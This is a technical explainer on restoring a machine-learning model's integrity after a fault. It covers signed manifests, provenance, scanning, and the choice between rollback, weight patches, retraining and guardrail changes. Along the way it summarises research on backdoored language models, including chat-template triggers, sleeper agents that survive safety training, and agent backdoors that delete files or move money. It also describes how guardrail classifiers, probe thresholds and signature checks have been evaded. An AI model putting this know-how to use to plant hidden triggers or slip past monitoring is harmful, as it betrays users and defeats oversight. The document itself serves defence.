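# Restoring the integrity of a machine-learning model after a fix: signing, provenance and scanning

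## What a fix changes in a model, and what integrity means

Users receive a machine-learning model as a set of files, and a repair replaces files or adds new ones. Publishers protect the files with cryptographic signatures, records of how they made the files, and scans for malicious content. Each of these applies to particular files, so the old ones do not fully cover the repaired model. Restoring the model's integrity means signing, documenting and scanning the new files, and checking that the fault has gone.

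Remediation is any change that removes or contains a fault. The operator can return to an earlier version (a rollback), edit or add to the model's weights (a weight patch), retrain the model, or change a guardrail. A guardrail is a control outside the main model's weights, such as a filter on inputs and outputs or a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation.

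### The files in a release

In an invented example, a company runs a customer-service assistant on a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training sets). At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which the publisher splits into four files, called shards, of about 3.5 gigabytes each. The shards come with a configuration file that lists the network's dimensions, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the network processes, and a chat template that puts conversations in the format used in training. A separate, smaller model, the guardrail classifier, checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. The release also includes a quantised copy, which stores the same weights at roughly four bits each instead of sixteen and so fits into one file of about 4 gigabytes.

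These nine files are all artefacts, meaning files that determine how the deployed system behaves. The system prompt is also an artefact, but this company keeps it in its own serving software, outside the model's directory.

Serialisation writes a model from memory to a file, and deserialisation loads it back. The file format affects security because a file in pickle, Python's own serialisation format, can run code as it loads, while safetensors, the format of the four shards, holds only numbers and a header.

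The chat template is a few kilobytes of text and easy to overlook, but it is a program that runs at every call. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models, so that hidden instructions entered the prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. They did not change the weights, and the altered files passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing open models. The quantised copy in the example uses the format they studied, GGUF, which packs weights, tokenizer settings and template into a single file. The release therefore contains the chat template twice, and a publisher who corrects only the separate template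 file leaves the copy inside the GGUF file unchanged.

### How records attach to files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a digest, a short string of fixed length that changes if any byte of the file changes. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, explains that signing software hashes the content first and then signs the digest. The signature proves cryptographically that the holder of a key or identity approved that digest.

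For a model of nine files, the publisher writes and signs a manifest that lists each file with its digest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard that works this way, in which one signature, stored in a separate file, covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends a single signed manifest over a signature per file, because separately signed files can fall out of sync and the user has to run many checks. In practice, it matters which files the signature covers. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of fifteen deployed models through wrapper scripts and configuration data alone, and they observe that operators routinely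 verify weights but protect these text files only weakly.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, for example that it passed a certain test. Provenance is the record of the inputs, process and people or systems that produced the artefact, and publishers usually distribute it as an attestation. A scanner is a program that inspects a model file for malicious content, and its result can also become an attestation. The in-toto project defines the common format for attestations. Under its *Statement layer specification*, a verifier matches a statement to a file purely by digest, and the file's name is optional. The specification mentions a vulnerability scan, whose result holds whatever the file is called. If a fix changes one byte of a file, the old scan result no longer applies to it, even if the file keeps its name.

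### Three questions under one word

A question about a model's integrity can mean any of three things. The approval question is whether the publisher approved these bytes. The origin question is whether the model was made in the way claimed, from the stated inputs. The content question is whether the model is free of malicious content and, after a fix, of the original fault.

CoSAI's guidance classifies signed claims in nearly the same way. An integrity claim links a model to a digest, a provenance claim links it to a process and its inputs, and a property claim links it to a quality such as a benchmark score. Each claim holds "as attested by identity A", so the user must first decide whether to trust A.

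Confirming that a model file was approved does not establish its origin. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this problem for quantised models, which third parties often produce. A user cannot tell from the original publisher's signature on the full-precision weights which quantised file to accept. If the third party signs the quantised file, the user learns who released it, but a dishonest third party can just as validly sign a file containing a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. Ordinary software has the same problem. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders took over the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so the product was already compromised before its release.

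SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users, defines integrity as protection against tampering and unauthorised modification. The definition excludes the quality of the code and the good faith of the producer. SLSA's catalogue of threats gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. A model that a publisher trains on poisoned data, by exactly the process it declares, would likewise have flawless provenance. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) counts a swapped model, a vulnerable training framework and poisoned data as separate risks. A signature check can catch the swap. For the other two, a provenance record helps only if it lists the framework or data at fault and somebody already knows that it is bad.

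Cryptographic methods cannot show whether what a model has learned is sound. Scanners can look for executable code in a file, but a fault in what the model has learned can be found only by testing its behaviour or studying its weights. The faulty release may have had a valid signature, accurate provenance and a clean scan. If so, producing the same records for the repaired model would establish nothing about the fault, and the publisher needs a new test aimed at it. Signing the test report helps others rely on the result, but the signature only shows who signed the report and that its wording has not changed. It does not show that the test was adequate.

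### What each fix changes in the example

Suppose version 2 of the assistant reveals other customers' order details when a message contains a certain phrase. The publisher had signed a manifest of all nine files for each version, and had issued provenance, scan results and behaviour tests for both. In the table, a record "lapses" when it no longer covers what the company runs. The old signature is still mathematically valid, but for a different set of files.

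| Remediation | Digests that change from version 2 | Version 2 records that lapse | Records that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to version 1 | Every file that differs between the versions; all return to digests already on record | All that concern the replaced files, and the version 2 signature | Version 1's signature, provenance, scans and tests, as of their dates |
| Weight patch within one shard | That shard, and the quantised copy once rebuilt | Signature; provenance and scans of the two files; behaviour tests | Provenance and scans of the other seven files |
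| Adapter (extra weights in a new file) | None of the nine; a tenth file appears, and the quantised copy changes if the publisher merges the adapter into it | Behaviour tests; the signature does not cover the tenth file | Provenance and scans of every unchanged file |
| Full retraining, same design and tokenizer | All four shards and the quantised copy | Signature; provenance and scans of the five files; behaviour tests | Provenance and scans of configuration, tokenizer, template and classifier |
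| Guardrail change: new classifier | The classifier | Signature; the classifier's own records; tests of the whole system | Provenance and scans of the other eight files; tests of the main model alone |
| Guardrail change: edited chat template | The template, and the quantised copy that contains it | Signature; records of both files; behaviour tests | Provenance and scans of the other seven files |
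| Guardrail change: edited system prompt | None in the directory | Tests of the whole system | Signature, provenance and all file scans |

Behaviour test results become invalid in nearly every row of the table, and scans of individual files much less often. A scan covers one file, but a behaviour test covers the whole assembled system, so changing any part of that system puts the test result in doubt. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) alters only some of the parameters, and argues for measuring and re-signing only those. This saves hashing time on a large model but doesn't make the old test results valid again.

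In the adapter and system prompt rows, the old signature still verifies on all nine files although the assistant now behaves differently, so an operator who checks only the signature will not see the change. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject components that the manifest does not list, which would catch an unlisted adapter. A system prompt in the company's own software needs its own manifest entry.

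If the publisher patches a shard but forgets to rebuild the quantised copy, laptop users still run the faulty version, even though its digest matches a validly signed manifest.

### The order of work after a fault

CoSAI's guidance on signing and its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) together cover most of the steps below. The steps are in this order largely because of how records attach to digests.

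1. Preserve evidence: copy the deployed files, prompts, outputs and logs, because a fix can overwrite the state from which investigators would learn where the fault lies.
2. Choose the fix, since the choice determines which files the build has to produce.
3. Build the new files and note their digests, so that the tests run on the bytes that will ship.
4. Test for the original fault and for new ones before the final scan, because a failed test sends the work back to the build and a rebuilt file needs another scan.
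5. Scan the files that passed, while the publisher can still withhold approval.
6. Sign the manifest, which fixes the set of digests that the attestations will name.
7. Attest to the provenance, the tests and the scans before deployment, so that the serving system can refuse a model that lacks them.
8. Deploy in stages and verify the files just before loading, keeping a way back until the new version has proved itself under real traffic.
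9. Retire the old version by withdrawing it and blocking its digests, since its signature will go on verifying for anyone who finds a copy.

A file from an outside source needs an additional scan before step 4, because loading it for a test could already run hostile code.

Guidance differs on the first step. CoSAI calls for forensic copies, including of the weights, before containment, while Microsoft's incident response advice puts containment before investigation. The two are compatible if copying does not count as investigating. Taking the assistant offline does not erase the weights of a signed release, but it might erase session memory and short-lived logs, so the team should save those first, and quickly if customers' data is still leaking. An emergency filter added in the meantime is itself a guardrail change, so the lapses listed in the table for that kind of change apply to it.

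Signing late also leaves a period between the end of training and publication when an insider could alter the model undetected, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible. The publisher can sign early and still reserve the release signature for step 6 by having the build system sign an attestation of the digests at step 3. If the digests at step 6 differ from the attested ones, a file changed in between.

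Model repair differs most from ordinary software repair in testing. A programmer can rerun the input that caused a crash and check that the crash is gone. But Microsoft notes that a model may respond to the same prompt with a harmful answer today and a different one tomorrow, so one clean answer to the trigger phrase proves little. The tester has to repeat the phrase, vary it, and report how often the fault returned.

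At step 8, practice lags behind the tools. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how server clusters fetch models, describes enforcement when models are downloaded as still manual. A new signature protects the company in the example only if someone there has arranged to check it.

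### What the evidence can establish

Controlled experiments give the firmest evidence of cause. Fogel and colleagues planted the fault themselves and left the weights unchanged, so they could attribute the fall in accuracy to the template. Their experiment cannot show how many templates in circulation have similar faults.

A specification defines what a record covers when everyone follows the rules, as with in-toto's matching by digest, but finding out whether anyone follows them requires measurement. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded the full build environment. An outsider would need that information to repeat the quantisation from the published record and compare the bytes. The finding covers what publishers of popular models disclose, not whether any of the 198 files is malicious or what publishers of less popular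 models do.

Incident reports show that an attack has worked outside the laboratory. In the Codecov case, which SLSA also lists, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location users downloaded the product from. One such case is enough to establish that the route exists, but organisations choose which incidents to publish, so the published cases are not a basis for estimating how often attacks happen. The advice from CoSAI and Microsoft on the order of work is practitioners' judgement, and it carries less weight than a measurement where the two conflict.

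## Choosing between rollback, weight patch, retraining and guardrail change

The company whose assistant reveals other customers' orders has to choose a fix before it can build, test or sign anything. The cause of the fault and the kind of retraining determine whether retraining is, as commonly argued, the thorough repair and a guardrail the temporary one. The publisher can train a new model from a starting point that predates the fault, or continue training the faulty model in the hope that the fault disappears. Most published experiments test continued training, which takes far less computation, and their results are mixed.

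### Speed, cost, reach and reversibility

The times in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates that depend on the size of the model and how much testing the publisher does.

| Fix | Speed | Cost | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes, if the old files are at hand | Every improvement made since the old version | Faults that arrived after the old version | Complete: deploy the newer files again |
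| Weight patch | Hours to days, once somebody has located the fault | Little computing, much testing for side effects | One identified behaviour, wherever the patched weights run | Complete while the old weights exist; an adapter can simply be left out |
| Continued training | Hours to days | Moderate | Behaviours that the new training data cover | Complete while the old weights exist |
| Retraining from a clean start | Weeks or more for a large model | Highest | Everything the model learned from the data now left out | Complete while the old weights exist |
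| Guardrail change | Minutes for a filter, about a day for a retrained classifier | Small per change, plus computing on every request and some false refusals | Only traffic that passes through the guardrail | Complete: restore the previous guardrail |

A rollback is fast because the old version already has its files, signature and tests, but it brings back every fault that the newer version corrected. It also works only if the old version is clean, which is hard to confirm when the problem is a backdoor, because a backdoor can go undetected through several releases.

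A guardrail change may not reach people who run the weights on their own machines. The company in the example distributes a quantised copy for laptops, and improving the classifier does nothing for anyone who runs that copy without the classifier. A weight patch reaches laptop users only if they download the new file.

Not every operator can apply every fix. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the robustness of the base model and leaves prompts, application-level filters and monitoring to the organisation that uses the model. A company that uses a model through an API can change its own filters the same day, but it depends on the provider for any change to the weights.

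### What the response frameworks advise

CoSAI's incident response framework sorts repairs by the level of the fault. At the data level, the team removes poisoned data and rebuilds the embeddings, the numerical index that a retrieval system searches. At the model level, it rolls back to a secure version and strengthens the guardrails. At the deployment level, it updates prompts and controls, and at the output level, it adds filtering. The framework puts retraining in the recovery phase, where it recommends recreating the model or retraining it "from trusted baselines".

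The forensic copies that CoSAI wants made before containment can also help with the repair. Some weight patches start from measurements on the faulty model, so a team that overwrites it without keeping a copy may be unable to patch it that way.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the work by time instead. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs, switches on content filters and restricts access. Over the first 24 hours, it extends these measures to variants of the input. The fix at source follows over days or weeks, and can include classifier updates as well as adjustments to the model. Microsoft treats lists of blocked inputs as triage, but a retrained guardrail as a lasting repair. Neither framework treats guardrails as inherently temporary.

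A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Microsoft does not consider a failure fixed just because it doesn't recur when the same prompt is rerun. It asks for tests across varied inputs and a monitoring period after each stage, with explicit criteria for ending that period.

One clean replay is weak evidence that the patch worked. If the patched assistant still leaks an order in 1% of attempts, a single replay comes back clean 99% of the time. The chance of *n* clean replays in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. The tester needs about 300 clean attempts to rule out a 1% leak rate with 95% confidence, and that result covers only the kinds of phrasing in the test.

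### Continued training on a faulty model

The best-known negative result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models safety training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the planted behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better. One of the backdoors made the model write vulnerable code. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that this code became slightly more frequent in one configuration after safety training, and that Hubinger and colleagues could not say whether the increase was noise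 or came from the model becoming more capable.

Later experiments show more precisely which kind of training fails. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. One trigger switched the output to French, and another made the model produce a fixed sentence. They then trained the models further on ordinary web text. The backdoors stayed active in the control runs, where this text contained no triggers. These runs show that the backdoors do not fade quickly by themselves, but at about 84 million tokens (word pieces) each, the runs were too short to rule out that much longer training would help.

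In the other runs, Bouger and colleagues inserted one trigger into 1% of the texts and kept the normal continuation after it, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This is a form of unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose one behaviour. It suppressed the targeted backdoor within 20 training steps and also suppressed some of the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger also disabled the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors almost always remained when the training targeted another kind. A publisher who knows one trigger can therefore remove its backdoor with little training, but cannot assume that this also removes any unknown ones.

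Huang and colleagues studied the harder case in which the defender does not know the trigger. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, as a tool-calling agent and planted backdoors that made it delete files or transfer money. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a different action, then trains that one away, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. Over 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the rest, the old trigger still worked to some degree or set off the new action instead. Training the second backdoor away then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one training objective and in 14 of 18 with another.

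These are good results for a defender who starts with no information, but they come from one model and from backdoors the researchers built themselves. When a model held two to four backdoors, the planting step erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also inspected the internal state of a repaired model that behaved normally and still found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers. This finding does not show whether later training could revive the behaviour. A publisher who uses the method should record the planted backdoor in the provenance, because an outside auditor who finds its remains could otherwise mistake them for an attack.

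The backdoor's location in the network also affects whether a repair works. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests, neither Safe LoRA nor Antidote reliably removed a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers for the rest of the network to process. Antidote deletes selected weights after fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that such repairs work on the middle layers and reach the embedding layer only indirectly.

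The evidence is more encouraging for faults that nobody planted. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents use further training to repair ten common faults, including jailbreaks (phrasings that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse), deception and the disclosure of personal information. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the model's score on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

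For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Five agents worked on each fault, and each agent's own computing cost about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour search would cost about $960 per fault, plus the GPUs.

A fix may remove only part of a fault. In two single runs on sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's mistaken belief, the agents' methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. That is an improvement for sycophancy, but a partial reduction like this would not fix a leak of customer data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a publisher's next release may well involve. They found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise,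 so a company that trains only on the one phrase from its incident report should expect to repair little beyond that phrase.

The method depends on a good test of the fault. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks can produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults with established benchmarks. A new fault in a deployed product usually has no benchmark, so the company has to write a test before an agent can optimise against it.

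Continued training can also damage what worked before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened a model's safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that reducing one fault can worsen another. When they used an agent to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agent address all ten faults together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on their safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

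### Weight patches and their side effects

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a weight patch for backdoors whose trigger the defender already knows. The patch needs no training run. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every word, and each list can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kim and colleagues average these lists over responses to prompts with the trigger, and separately over responses to prompts without it. The difference between the two averages, after some cleaning, gives a backdoor direction *b*.

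The obvious patch is to change the weights so that no layer produces any output along *b*. Kim and colleagues tried this, and the model became more willing to answer harmful requests. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses when it refuses. So they estimate four refusal directions as well and take *u*, the part of *b* that is at right angles to all four. For a layer's output matrix *W*, the patched matrix is

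*W′* = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

Multiplying *W′* by *b*ᵀ gives zero because *b*ᵀ*u* equals ‖*u*‖², so the edit removes the backdoor component. Multiplying *W′* by any refusal direction gives the same result as before, because *u* has no component along those directions. Each edit also changes the inputs to later layers, so Kim and colleagues work upwards from layer 12 to layer 34 and correct the drift in refusal after each step.

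Across several model families, the method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences Kim and colleagues compared, including 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code, and it changed ordinary output the least. The result comes from a preprint still under review, and they planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning. The method also assumes that someone has already found the trigger, and finding it is a separate and difficult problem.

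Although the edit is mathematically small, it affects twenty-three consecutive layers, which would probably be spread over most of the four shards in the example, so most of the shard digests would change and the company would have to rebuild the quantised copy. It should test that copy separately, because rounding the weights to four bits might distort such a small change.

The same technique shows why patches need broad testing. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Arditi and colleagues suppressed a model's ability to refuse by removing a single direction from its weights. A patch aimed at something else can accidentally weaken that ability, and testing only the trigger would not reveal it.

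There is less evidence on whether edits last. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which backdoors inserted by model editing survived later fine-tuning. That suggests edits can last, but those edits were attacks, and a repair may not last as well. Until someone tests this, the publisher should repeat the trigger tests after every later training run.

An adapter doesn't change the original weights, and the operator can withdraw it by leaving out one file. However, anyone who loads the base model without the adapter gets the faulty behaviour back. If the fault is serious, the publisher should merge the adapter into the weights and sign the merged files, or configure the serving system to refuse to load the base model without the adapter.

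### What guardrails catch and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of a guardrail in production. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and describes an attempt to reduce both figures.

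The main change was to judge each answer together with the question that produced it. A second change saved computing by first screening exchanges with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers as input and takes very little computing to run. The probe sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, about 5.5% of traffic in the final system.

Paid testers tried to get each design to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

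| Guardrail design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, oldest design = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

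The fall in computation is large and clear, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the oldest design. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe on its own let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. However, fixed sets make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks in them don't adapt to it. Expert testers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and much effort, found attacks that worked on most questions against the third design in the table.

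A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and other guardrails block acceptable requests more often. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the open classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. When the task was to catch instructions hidden in the data an agent processes, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The classifier was built to detect harmful content and was less effective against this different fault. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), false alarm rates on the same harmless prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. An operator therefore can't assume that a published block rate will apply to its own fault.

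One advantage of a guardrail is that the operator can retrain it quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier at the security company Sangfor. When staff confirm a new threat, a set of AI agents writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the classifier and redeploys it. This takes 16 to 24 hours with about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Two of the researchers work for Sangfor, and no outsider has checked the production figures, but the speed is plausible for a model this small.

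Responding quickly to threats also creates signing work. If each of the 14 threats led to its own release, the company would have to sign and test a new classifier about every four days.

Repairing a model can cause its guardrails to fail. Shire and Kim took probes with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and replaced the underlying model with an updated one, leaving the probes and threshold unchanged. In ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset they measured, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In one, it fell by at least half. A standard measure of how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones barely moved, so a team that monitored only that measure would have missed the change. Probes have this problem because they depend on the model's internal numbers. A separate classifier that takes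 only text as input, like the one in the example, does not have it in the same form.

Shire and Kim corrected the rate by running a stored reference set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold, which brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But an attacker could then target the stored prompts. Ten well-chosen harmful prompts in a reference set of 1,000 left the probe flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The threshold and reference prompts both affect how the deployed system behaves, so they belong in the signed manifest with the classifier. A rollback also changes the model, so the old threshold should be restored with the old weights.

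### When retraining is the thorough fix

Retraining removes the cause of data poisoning if the publisher discards the poisoned examples and starts from weights that predate them. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data did not do so in the control runs of Bouger and colleagues. They also cite work in which a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to compromise a model regardless of its size, so removing most of them may not be sufficient. If the poison was in a base model obtained from a supplier, the publisher has to switch to another base model or rely on the supplier.

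When a model leaks a fact, the first step is to find where the fact came from. A customer-service assistant probably gets order details from a database while it answers, in which case its weights don't contain them. Retraining might make the assistant less likely to reveal other customers' orders, but the thorough repair is an access rule that gives it only the current customer's records. That rule is a guardrail because it lies outside the weights, and it is a permanent fix. If the leak comes from stored conversations, CoSAI's advice for systems with memory is to reset the memory, isolate sessions and purge the history.

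If the model did memorise the records in training, a filter can stop it from outputting them in the company's own service, but every copy of the weights still contains them. Unlearning might suppress them, but Huang and colleagues found traces of a backdoor after removing it, which is a reason for caution. Their finding concerns planted behaviour, and memorised facts may behave differently. Of the fixes, only retraining without the records ensures that they are gone, because the new model never sees them. Copies that others have already downloaded will still contain them.

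No fix for jailbreaks is final, because attackers keep finding new phrasings. Further training makes the model more resistant, and Chen and colleagues' agents achieved this partly by combining safety training with direct edits to the refusal direction. But Ming and colleagues point out that safety training takes substantial resources to update, and that a model relying on it alone has no other protection if that training fails. For a hosted service, a classifier that the operator retrains every few days is more durable. For weights that other people run, training is the main protection the publisher can supply, since users can leave out the classifier.

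Malicious code in a model file is separate from what the model learned. The code may run when the file loads, before any prompt arrives, so a filter on prompts and answers cannot stop it. Retraining could make matters worse, because the training job would begin by loading the file. The publisher has to replace the file with a clean one, preferably in a format such as safetensors, and treat every machine that loaded the old file as compromised. An altered chat template is also separate from what the model learned. Fogel and colleagues' attack left the weights untouched, so retraining them would not repair the template.

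### From the cause of the fault to the fix

The publisher signs the whole manifest again whenever a file on it changes. The fourth column lists the files that need new scans and provenance because their digests change. Any change to the main weights also calls for rechecking the threshold of every probe that depends on them. While the cause is still being investigated, the first measures for several rows can run together.

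| Cause of the fault | First measure | Lasting fix | Files with new digests | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest update introduced it | Roll back | Correct the update and release it again | None for the rollback, if the old release is intact and its signature still valid | Current tests on the old version, including for faults that the update had corrected |
| Poisoned data, trigger known | Filter the trigger; roll back if an older version predates the poison | Retrain from a clean start; otherwise unlearning or a targeted patch | Changed shards and the quantised copy | The trigger and variants of it, refusals, general ability |
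| Poisoned data, trigger unknown | Restrict tools and access | Retrain from a trusted base model | All shards and the quantised copy; configuration and tokenizer if the base model changes | All behaviour tests, and a search for planted behaviour |
| Private record memorised in the weights | Filter outputs; withdraw the weights | Retrain without the record | All shards and the quantised copy | Many attempts to extract the record, general ability |
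| Private data from a database or session memory | Cut the connection; clear the memory | Access rule for each customer | The file that holds the rule, if the manifest lists it | The whole system, with several customers' accounts |
| Jailbreak | Filter the known phrasing | Retrained classifier; safety training too if others run the weights | The classifier; shards and quantised copy if the weights change | The attack and variants of it, false refusals |
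| Malicious code in a weight file | Stop loading the file; isolate affected machines | Clean file in a format without executable code | The replaced file | Scans of all files, and a comparison of behaviour before and after |
| Altered chat template | Stop serving the affected copies | Correct template, both as a separate file and inside the quantised copy | The template and the quantised copy | The whole system, with and without the trigger |

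## What a new signature proves

Suppose the company patches the third of its four shards, rebuilds the quantised copy and signs the nine files as version 3. Verifying the signature shows who approved these files and that nobody has changed them since. Version 2 passed the same check while it was leaking customers' orders, so the check cannot show that the patch worked. Version 2 still passes today, so the company needs further measures to keep it out of use.

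### From files to a signed manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. The specification's reference library, documented in Sigstore's *model_signing*, separates hashing, signing and verifying. Signing the example model takes five steps.

1. Hash each file. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the library computes one SHA-256 digest per file unless the publisher chooses otherwise. An accidental change has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving such a digest the same.
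2. Build the manifest. For the example it has nine entries, a few kilobytes of text for about 18 gigabytes of weights.
3. Put the manifest in canonical form. The same list can have its entries in a different order or with different spacing, and each variant would have its own digest, so signer and verifier need one fixed way of writing it. CoSAI suggests also computing a root digest here, a single value that stands for the whole list and lets other documents refer to the model.
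4. Sign the manifest. The library first writes it in the in-toto format for attestations.
5. Store the result in a small separate file, the bundle. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the bundle holds the manifest, the signature and the material for checking it, such as a public key or a certificate.

The verifier first checks that the signature is valid and comes from an accepted signer. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the digests with those in the signed manifest. If someone checks the patched files against version 2's bundle, the comparison looks like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

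| File | Version 2's signed manifest | Patched files on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 3 | 7c1e… | 91b4… | Mismatch |
| Quantised copy | e05a… | 3fd8… | Mismatch |
| Shards 1, 2 and 4 | Three digests | The same three | Match |
| Configuration, tokenizer, chat template, classifier | Four digests | The same four | Match |

A single mismatch makes the whole verification fail. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a small open model and then deleting its configuration file. The tool stopped with the message "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because the signature was genuine and only the comparison had failed. Sigstore's *Releases* notes that version 1.1.0 of the library added details of the cause to the message.

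By default, an extra file also makes verification fail, so the check would catch an adapter added to version 2's directory. Version 1.1.0 of the library introduced an option to ignore unlisted files, and turning it on lets the adapter through. The library checks only the model's directory, so it misses an adapter stored elsewhere whether or not the option is on.

Publishers can exclude files when they sign. According to the documentation, this option is for files that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher doesn't distribute, but the library cannot determine whether a file affects behaviour. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has listed the excluded files, and the verifier skips them automatically. A user should therefore read that list before relying on the result.

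The check also depends on the program that runs it. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could report success and return a success code after verification had failed. Until version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, an automated deployment that relied on that return code could have loaded altered files. An operator can catch such faults by repeating Red Hat's test on a spare copy of the model whenever the tool changes and confirming that the deployment rejects it.

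### Keys, certificates and login identities

OMS lets the publisher sign with a bare key, with a key that a certificate authority vouches for, or through Sigstore, an open-source service that ties signatures to login identities. The manifest is the same in all three cases, but who the verifier has to trust depends on the method.

| | Bare key | Certificate chain | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs beforehand | The publisher's public key | A root certificate and the publisher's name | The publisher's identity, the login provider and Sigstore's root keys |
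| Whom the verifier trusts | The publisher, and whoever delivered the public key | The publisher and the certificate authority | The publisher, the login provider, and Sigstore's certificate authority and log |
| What a thief needs | The private key | The private key, or a wrongly issued certificate | Access to the account or to the automated build |
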